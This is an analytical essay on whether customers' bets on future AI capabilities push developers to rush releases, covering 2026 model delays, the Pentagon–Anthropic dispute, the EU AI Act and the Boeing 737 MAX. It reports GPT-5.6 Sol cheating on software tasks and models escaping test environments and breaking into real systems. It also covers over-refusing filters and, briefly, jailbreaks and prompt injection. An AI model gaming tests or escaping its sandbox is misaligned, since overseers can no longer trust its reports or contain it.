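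The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let users search for security flaws with Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. It still worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, and the model was relaunched with these stronger safeguards. Amazon's role is hard to interpret because it sells Claude through its cloud service and has invested heavily in Anthropic, but also trains competing models.

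OpenAI had to limit its own release in the same month. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Altman thought this was the fastest way to a wide release, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later. OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

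The extra weeks gave customers a chance to learn about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The government had asked for the preview because of hacking, but a firm about to hand its programming over to Sol would have wanted to know about the cheating too.

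During the preview, a customer that urgently needed GPT-5.6 had to satisfy both OpenAI and the government, so it had reason to lobby both. It is still largely unknown who asked for early access to GPT-5.6 or Mythos, and on what grounds. The reports name Amazon, which complained that a safeguard was too weak, but no firm that wanted a model sooner because it had already dismissed the people who used to do the work.

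Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June had no equally good model to switch to. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of realistic remote-work assignments. That was about double the score of the next-best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which customers could still use. But few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale, so the shutdown tested their patience much less than it would have six months later, when some firms might have moved whole departments to the model.

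The test result also shows that some firms have acted far ahead of what AI can do. A model that fails five out of six such projects cannot replace a remote worker, though it may do much of a support agent's work.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

If restrictions drive customers away, Anthropic's accounts for the following months should show some sign of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. The percentages exaggerate the slowdown because the company was much smaller in the spring. Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8bn in the second quarter and $5.4bn in the third.

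Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that it could lose customers because of government action. It mentioned the June shutdown and the dispute with the Pentagon, and said similar restrictions could come again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers might reasonably hesitate to build their operations on a model that can suddenly become unavailable.

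The timing does not fit this explanation well. Most of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. If so, growth stalled after Fable 5 had returned. Blodget used an early revenue figure that was slightly too low, so growth within the quarter was probably slightly faster than he estimated. Customers may also have taken a month or two to act on decisions they made in June.

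Competition fits the timing better. OpenAI released a new model in July, Anthropic's large customers Meta and Microsoft began using more of their own AI tools, and Chinese developers offered open models at low prices, according to Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026). Huxiu also reported that Anthropic had deliberately limited its revenue from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. That would mean Anthropic turned away some paying customers to protect its technology.

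Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600m compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have been roughly $17.6bn and would have grown 52% instead of 47%. This assumes customers would have bought as much at the old prices, which is doubtful.

Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. At the end of September, existing customers as a group were still paying about nine times as much as a year before, but growth in their purchases had slowed. Anthropic learned that a few months with a less competitive model could cost it billions of dollars in expected revenue, which is a strong reason to hurry the next one. It would have learned the same if its customers had not bet on future AI capabilities.

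### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several ways in which the company was slowing itself down. Some press reports ran them together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, treated a delay in training as a six-week delay in releasing a model. Three of the measures affect customers quite differently:

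| Measure | What has to wait | Length | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | The first stage of training the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The next generation may come later |
| Pause on general release | The public launch of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve | They wait for models that may already exist |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | No wait for the new model itself, but later ones may improve more slowly |

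Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining to improve its security against theft and the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer than six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that customers keep everything they have now. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals rather than considering what customers would lose.

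Lifland (2026), an outside forecaster, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although his group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic can use the extra weeks to improve the eventual model because its other research continues. The imaginary firm that loses $0.67m for each month its model is late would lose about $0.9m by waiting six more weeks, but less than $0.1m by waiting three more days. Its loss would probably fall between these figures, because Lifland's estimate is for AI progress in general and the firm may be waiting for one particular model.

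Of the three measures, only the pause on general release directly affects whether a model is released. Anthropic had found that its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models, so it delayed some launches until it could improve the filters. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei called these delays costly. They are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim about customer pressure, because Anthropic held models back despite impatient customers and huge bills for computing capacity.

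Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic gave up, because Amodei did not name the models or say how late they would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this is sometimes true but says that at other times Anthropic has made no such sacrifice or has had no choice. After the summer, Anthropic may have had little choice about its filters, because the government had shown in June that it would shut a model down over a jailbreak. Launching with weak filters could have hurt the company more than waiting.

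Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had completed the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks earlier. Computing capacity was scarce, so Anthropic could have used any machines it did not need for pretraining to serve paying customers.

There was plenty of pressure for caution by then. Models from several developers had escaped from their test environments over the summer, and some had broken into real systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei's account mentions customers only as another possible influence towards caution. He writes that job candidates who choose Anthropic for its responsible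 practices make other companies interested in those practices, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

Gangwar (2026) explained in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the 14-day wait applies to Anthropic's own use of a new model for building better ones. The company can still sell the model during that time. Even so, the wait could matter more to customers in the long run than the delay in pretraining. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait as AI took over more of the research, AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Some firms that have cut office staff early are counting on AI close to that capable. Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry.

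Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors do not mind delays and that developers therefore have less reason to fear them. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and new shares often swing by that much. Some buyers may have been responding to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. The company had also told investors earlier about a delay of more than a month in training. This was probably the same delay, in which case part of the announcement was not new to them.

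A share price is weak evidence about customers in any case. The first press reports covered the reactions of investors, forecasters and safety researchers but not of any customer, which is not surprising after a few days. A firm waiting for the next Claude model had no release date before the announcement, so it cannot easily work out how long the delay is. Customers waiting for one of the postponed launches might know more if Anthropic had given them early access or told them when to expect it.

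### Telling customers' bets from rivalry

Rivalry between developers could explain every hurried release described here. To find out whether customers' bets also add pressure, we need cases in which rivalry and those bets would have different effects.

A developer that is well ahead has little to fear from rivals for a while, so if it hurries a release anyway, pressure from customers becomes a more likely explanation. The closest example is Anthropic with Mythos, which it held back. This is evidence against a strong effect of customers' bets, but it is not decisive, because most customers did not know in advance what Mythos could do and few would have planned around it.

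Simultaneous delays would be even more useful for isolating demand-side pressure, because no developer gains on a rival when all the leading models are late. For a few days at the end of June 2026, the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. If firms complained to the government then because their own plans were failing, their complaints would have reflected almost nothing but demand-side pressure. There is no public record of such complaints, and the period was probably too short to produce many. A slowdown lasting several months would be a much better test.

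Release dates are another clue. A developer worried about rivals would tend to launch just before or after they do, while one worried about committed customers would tend to launch before large contracts come up for renewal or before those customers plan to close a department. GPT-4o's launch the day before Google's conference fits the first pattern. Checking for the second requires seeing the contracts.

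It would also help to know which customers get a limited model first. A developer that only wants to keep its revenue should favour the customers who spend the most. If a smaller customer got access before them because it had already laid off its staff, that would be good evidence that customers' bets influence developers. OpenAI and the government must both have had a list of the customers approved for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic knows which organisations received Mythos and when.

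Anthropic could also compare how customers behaved after it shut off Fable 5 in June. If firms that had reorganised around AI moved more of their work to other developers than similar firms that had not, that would show their bets made them quicker to leave. Moving less would show that the difficulty of switching kept them in place. Anthropic's published accounts combine all these customers, so they do not show which happened.

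The most direct evidence would be an internal record of a developer shortening a test to meet a customer's deadline. The closest public evidence is the tester's remark about demand for o3, but the tester may not have been present when OpenAI set the date. Better records may well exist. For instance, the Responsible Scaling Officer's reviews of Anthropic's major contracts should show whether a customer has ever asked for a model by a certain date and how Anthropic responded.

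## Customers who ask for more safety and customers who ask for fewer limits

A firm that has dismissed staff because it expects a better model wants that model soon, but it also suffers most if the model fails. Suppose a support department has shrunk from 100 people to 50 and uses an AI agent for half of its 1,000 questions a day. If the agent breaks down for five working days, 2,500 questions go unanswered. With its original 100 people, the department could have answered every question.

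A capability bet therefore raises the cost of failure as well as the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the committed firm $0.67m and the uncommitted firm $0.42m. Suppose a serious failure would cost the committed firm $10m, because it has nobody to take over, and the uncommitted firm $2m. Another month of testing would then be worth the wait for the committed firm if it cut the chance of such a failure by about 7 percentage points, while the uncommitted firm would need a cut of 21 points. The bet makes the committed firm more willing to wait because it multiplies the cost of failure by five and the cost of delay by only 1.6. This holds only if the extra month is spent looking for failures that would hurt the firm.

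Even a cautious customer has little reason to ask for a later release, though, because it can buy the model on the first day and test it before relying on it. The US Department of War and its cloud providers test each new Claude model Anthropic supplies before approving it for operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An earlier release gives such a customer more time for its own tests. A firm that has dismissed the people who could run those tests has to rely more on the developer's tests.

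### Safety as a selling point

Large buyers make suppliers prove that their products are secure. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. In June 2025, Claude received the government's highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. A month later, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. A developer that had neglected security would have had trouble winning that business. But these certifications mainly concern whether a system protects the government's data and keeps intruders out, so a model could pass them and still help a stranger make a weapon.

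Surveys suggest that firms have good reason to want reliable models. In McKinsey's summer 2025 survey, about half of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one problem, and nearly a third of all respondents reported harm from inaccurate output. But corporate buyers' loudest complaint in 2026 was about money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A firm under pressure to show savings may well choose a cheaper model over a safer one.

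Insurers could encourage safety by charging less to firms that use safer models. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Firms without cover pay for the AI's mistakes themselves, which gives them another reason to want a reliable model. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophe. If nobody will insure against a catastrophe, insurers can't use lower premiums to reward developers for preventing one.

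Anthropic has long argued that being careful is good for business. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, because no customer asks for a less safe product. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages from the company's S-1 warning investors that any safety incident or controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business. Lansing thinks talking openly about risk is also good publicity, since it makes the company look trustworthy.

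It is hard to tell how many customers chose Anthropic for safety, because its models have also been very good at programming. Growth slowed when they compared poorly with OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, so safety evidently did not fully make up for weaker models. Incidents are also much more visible to customers than testing is. A developer that fears a scandal can test more thoroughly, but it can also publish less about what its tests find. Anthropic says in its filing that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors, which is a reason to publish less.

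### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Customers will pay for a safeguard that protects them. One example is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent follows them. Suppose a firm's agent reads a million emails a year, of which 20 contain such an attack, and each successful attack costs the firm $100,000. A defence that stops 18 of them saves $1.8m. If it also wrongly blocks one email in a thousand, and each takes up $5 of an employee's time, that costs $5,000. The firm still gains nearly $1.8m, so it would pay more for a model with this defence.

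Suppose an AI model has a filter that blocks questions that might help someone make a biological weapon. A drug company's researchers ask the model a million questions a year, and the filter wrongly blocks one in 200. If each of those 5,000 refusals wastes $20 of a researcher's time, the company loses $100,000 a year. Nobody at the company is trying to make a weapon, so filtering its account prevents almost no harm. The company would be better off with a rival developer's model that had no filter.

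The filter may still be well worth having. If it costs 1,000 companies $100,000 each a year, or $100m in total, and prevents $1bn of expected harm a year by stopping the few dangerous people who open accounts, society gains $900m a year. But all 1,000 companies have a reason to complain about it, while most of the people it protects aren't customers and don't know it exists. A developer that learned about safety only from its sales team would strengthen the defence against prompt injection and weaken the biology filter.

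In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. An agency that studies dangerous diseases is likely to ask some of the same questions as a person planning to spread one. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A drug company with a large contract could make a similar argument for an exception, and each exempted account is another that a thief or rogue employee could misuse.

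Harm to outsiders sometimes affects the buyer too. A criminal using Claude can hack a bank that also uses it, so banks benefit from filters against cyberattacks. But the bank benefits from the filters on other people's accounts, whether or not it is a customer itself, so it would do best with strict filters on every account but its own.

The shutdown of Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026 gave customers a more direct stake in misuse filters. For a firm that had moved a department onto the model, a weak filter would have been as disruptive as a technical failure. Customers who remember this have a reason to ask about filters even if they don't care about misuse, though they only need one good enough to satisfy the government.

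### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude with no restrictions beyond the law. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 and already had looser terms than other customers. Their version, Claude Gov, assigned risk scores to requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block requests. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

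In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the company's executives that their concerns were "understandable" but that his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

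Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
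|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended the February orders and the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and cancelled the older-law designation |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |
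| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Received Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose sweeping penalties. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, an under secretary had written to its chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later held talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model.

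The appeals court was applying a law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government wants, even if their intentions are good. Anthropic said that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Any customer with frontier dependence is in a similar position, because it can test its current model but must trust somebody to train the next one.

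Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, the label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

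The dispute concerned use after release, and there is no sign that the Pentagon had dismissed people in anticipation of a better Claude. It came closest to a bet on capabilities when it wanted permission to use the model for autonomous weapons, which the developer thought was beyond the model. The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the law should settle such questions, not a supplier. That is a serious argument about who should govern the military, but it has no bearing on whether the model is reliable enough for that use.

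### What the dispute meant for other customers

Losing the Pentagon's business would hardly have hurt Anthropic, because the agreement was worth at most $100m a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's other customers was much more dangerous. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons.

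Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while the California court's order was blocking most of the measures. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic warned in its S-1 of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. It said customers might delay or decide against purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reported. It also told investors that its public positions might lead to worse treatment in government contracts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

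These customers mostly wanted a supplier that the government would not suddenly ban, rather than fewer limits on Claude. A developer can most easily offer that by giving the government what it wants. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, also warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling would leave contractors less certain of where they stand. Unlike most customers, who can only complain or leave, the government could also frighten away a developer's other customers.

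Anthropic kept its two restrictions anyway, which shows that a developer can refuse a very powerful customer. The restrictions were public and easy to explain, which probably helped. If the Pentagon had privately asked Anthropic to cut testing by a week, its staff and other customers would have had no clear public limit to defend.

### European companies and the AI Act

Customers can also try to change the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and BNP Paribas, asked the European Commission in an open letter to pause the main duties of the EU's AI Act for two years. Most of them run companies that use AI, but the head of the French developer Mistral also signed. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and the rules for companies that make general-purpose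 models. The rules for general-purpose models require the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce severe risks.

In the letter, the signatories complained of unclear and overlapping rules, which they said threatened European industry's ability to use AI at the scale global competition required. They therefore gave their own plans for AI as a reason, but only in general terms. They did not say that they had already cut staff or needed a particular model by a certain date. A company in that position might have found the argument awkward to make in public.

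The Commission rejected a pause within days, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 as planned. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies got much of what they wanted on the rules for users, but not on those for frontier developers. How much their letter contributed is hard to say, because the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were late, and the American government and many technology companies were also pressing the EU to relax its rules.

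Postponing a legal rule is different from lowering a developer's standards for releasing a model. Giving a bank 16 more months to document how its hiring software works does not require any frontier developer to test its next model less. Even if the EU had paused the duties for general-purpose models, each developer would have decided for itself whether to lower its standards. Anthropic has lobbied for some rules that, as its S-1 acknowledges, could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Such rules would slow its rivals too, and Lansing suspects that the company mainly wants to write them itself.

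The postponement could still affect developers indirectly. A bank that must show regulators that its hiring software is accurate and fair will ask its supplier for evidence, and the supplier will ask the developer of the underlying model. The bank has less need to ask until December 2027, so a developer that has paid to produce such evidence will find it harder to win customers with it before then.

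## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Space Shuttle

No public inquiry has yet examined a frontier AI developer's internal records to find out whether customers influenced a release. Investigators have done this at Boeing, after 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes, and at NASA, after 14 people died in two Space Shuttle accidents. In both programmes, customers had planned around a product before it could do what its seller had promised.

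Such inquiries follow disasters, so they can show how customers' plans affect a safety decision but not how often they do. Boeing's 777X is a useful comparison because airlines planned around it too, and it is seven years late.

### Why Boeing built the MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines, and promised it would burn up to 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering replacing its rival 737 with a completely new aircraft towards the end of the decade. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff in January 2011 that customers struggled to see why an old design with new engines made sense.

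A few months later, the chief executive of American Airlines called his counterpart at Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing dropped the idea of a new design and offered a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the re-engined 737, which Boeing had not yet firmly decided to build. By the end of August, five airlines had committed to 496 of the re-engined 737s, and Boeing launched the aircraft as the 737 MAX.

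American's threat to leave worked because Airbus had a competing plane to sell, so the call combined customer pressure with competition. It changed what Boeing built and how soon, but did not lower a safety standard. Putting new engines on an old design can be safe, and new designs have their own dangers, as when regulators grounded Boeing's all-new 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires.

The order was also a fairly low-risk capability bet. American had committed to an aircraft that did not yet exist, but it had also ordered Airbus aircraft and could keep flying its existing planes if the MAX was late.

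### The promise about pilot training

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted to switch their pilots to the MAX cheaply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has five levels of training, from A (the lightest) to E, for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft. One of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer without a flight simulator.

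In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer to fly the MAX. The contract obliged Boeing to take at least $1m off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 on firm order and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200m and $391m. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12m to $15m on each MAX, so the discount would have cut its profit on each aircraft sold to Southwest by about 7% or 8%.

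The discount depended on a regulator's decision rather than a delivery date, so Boeing had in effect promised a customer the outcome of a safety review more than four years before the FAA reached its provisional conclusion. In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning the idea. By February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 was warning colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were not enough simulators. For those airlines, relying on the promise had become close to a capability bet, because they could not have trained their pilots in time if it had proved false.

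Boeing would have wanted Level B training even without the Southwest contract. Switching to Airbus is expensive for an airline full of 737 pilots because it must retrain them. The more training the MAX required, the less an airline would save by staying with Boeing.

### How the promise shaped MCAS

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than the old ones, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried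 to pull it up.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least six internal documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, its customers or their pilots. Boeing said it had not been required to share these documents with the FAA.

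The best evidence that the training promise affected safety comes from a meeting in June 2013. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. That year, an engineer suggested fitting a computer-based airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

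On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In August the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that pilots could finish it in about two hours.

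Some customers wanted more training than Boeing had promised. When several foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions in 2017, the chief technical pilot strongly opposed the idea and talked at least one of them out of it. He had written that March that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training and "will not allow that to happen." Boeing could have sold those airlines extra training. But its promise to some customers gave it a reason to discourage the others, because if one airline had decided that its pilots needed a simulator, regulators and other airlines might have asked why the rest did not.

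Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The next day's pilots did not know about this. A crew that had practised the failure would have had a better chance, although a simulator course that left out MCAS might not have helped.

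The training promise explains fairly well why Boeing played down MCAS and why pilots knew so little about it. It does not directly explain why MCAS relied on one sensor. No published finding shows that anyone chose a single sensor to avoid simulator training, and the chief project engineer told the committee that he did not know about the single sensor when he approved the redesign. But if Boeing had presented MCAS as a new system, the FAA would have examined it more closely and might have noticed that it relied on one sensor.

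### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of its checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. At first the FAA delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, it had delegated nearly nine in ten, including the flight controls.

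An authorized representative agreed to the 2013 plan not to emphasise that MCAS was new. In 2016, another raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later led to the crashes. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it either. Not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules.

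In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not cover which customers were waiting. A representative who delayed the MAX would have disappointed managers and colleagues, and probably knew little about Southwest's contract. A customer's terms can influence someone who has never seen them, because executives turn the terms into a design objective that then comes up in meetings.

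Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sign off on AI models and, like Boeing's representatives, work for the company whose product they assess. Boeing's representatives, however, also had a formal duty to a regulator.

### What the MAX inquiry supports

The second half of the chain is better documented for the MAX than for any AI model. Under the Southwest contract, Boeing would lose money if it disappointed the customer, and minutes from 2013 show employees describing a safety-critical system in a way that would attract less scrutiny. However, no available document connects the two. The minutes mention cost, certification and training but not Southwest, so the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could show that Boeing had a motive, but not that this contract determined how employees described the system.

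The first half is weaker. Airlines did plan around the MAX, but most could have kept flying their existing aircraft if it had been late. They had not done anything as hard to undo as dismissing half their pilots.

The amounts also suggest that Southwest's contract was only part of the motive. An analyst's estimate reported in HeraldNet's *Boeing faces 5 billion tab on 737 Max simulator training* covered 385 aircraft in service and 4,543 on order, or about $1m each. Avoiding simulator training for every customer could therefore have been worth more than ten times as much to Boeing as avoiding the discount to Southwest.

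By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19bn. For a company that cared only about money, saving $391m would justify raising the risk of such a disaster by at most about two percentage points, and saving $5bn by up to 26 points. This calculation leaves out the deaths, and nobody at Boeing is known to have made it.

Southwest had written a contract that rewarded Boeing for avoiding a training requirement, and it too lost money when its MAX aircraft were grounded. The grounding reduced its operating income by $830m in 2019, more than twice the most it could have gained from the discount.

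The committee named many other causes. It listed competition with Airbus first among the production pressures, and also blamed false assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing, and FAA managers who overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 the programme cut 2,000 hours of planned testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Former employees told investigators that financial targets had gradually displaced engineering since Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Other problems arose outside Boeing, such as the refurbished sensor that a Lion Air mechanic installed the day before the crash.

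Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason for more caution about the report's judgments than about the emails and minutes it cites. A draft FAA review from February 2019 found that Boeing had broken no regulations in certifying MCAS. If that is right, the certification rules were already weak enough for Boeing to get MCAS approved without breaking them.

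Airlines have less choice than AI customers. Airbus was the only other large supplier, orders take years to deliver, and pilots need retraining. An AI customer that can change models within weeks is more likely to leave than to negotiate a penalty. The reported terms of Anthropic's contracts contain nothing like Southwest's discount. The equivalent would be a refund the developer owed whenever its safety tests led it to restrict a model.

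The law also differs. An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, so Boeing needed the FAA to accept its account of MCAS. American law sets no such general requirement for frontier models, although the government intervened in two releases in June 2026. A developer under pressure can often change the requirements it sets for itself, which makes the last link of the chain easier to complete in AI than in aviation.

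Aircraft engineers also have a better idea than AI developers of what can go wrong. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. AI developers can't make such an estimate for a catastrophe because they have no record of past failures to base it on. Despite its estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

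### The 777X, which is seven years late

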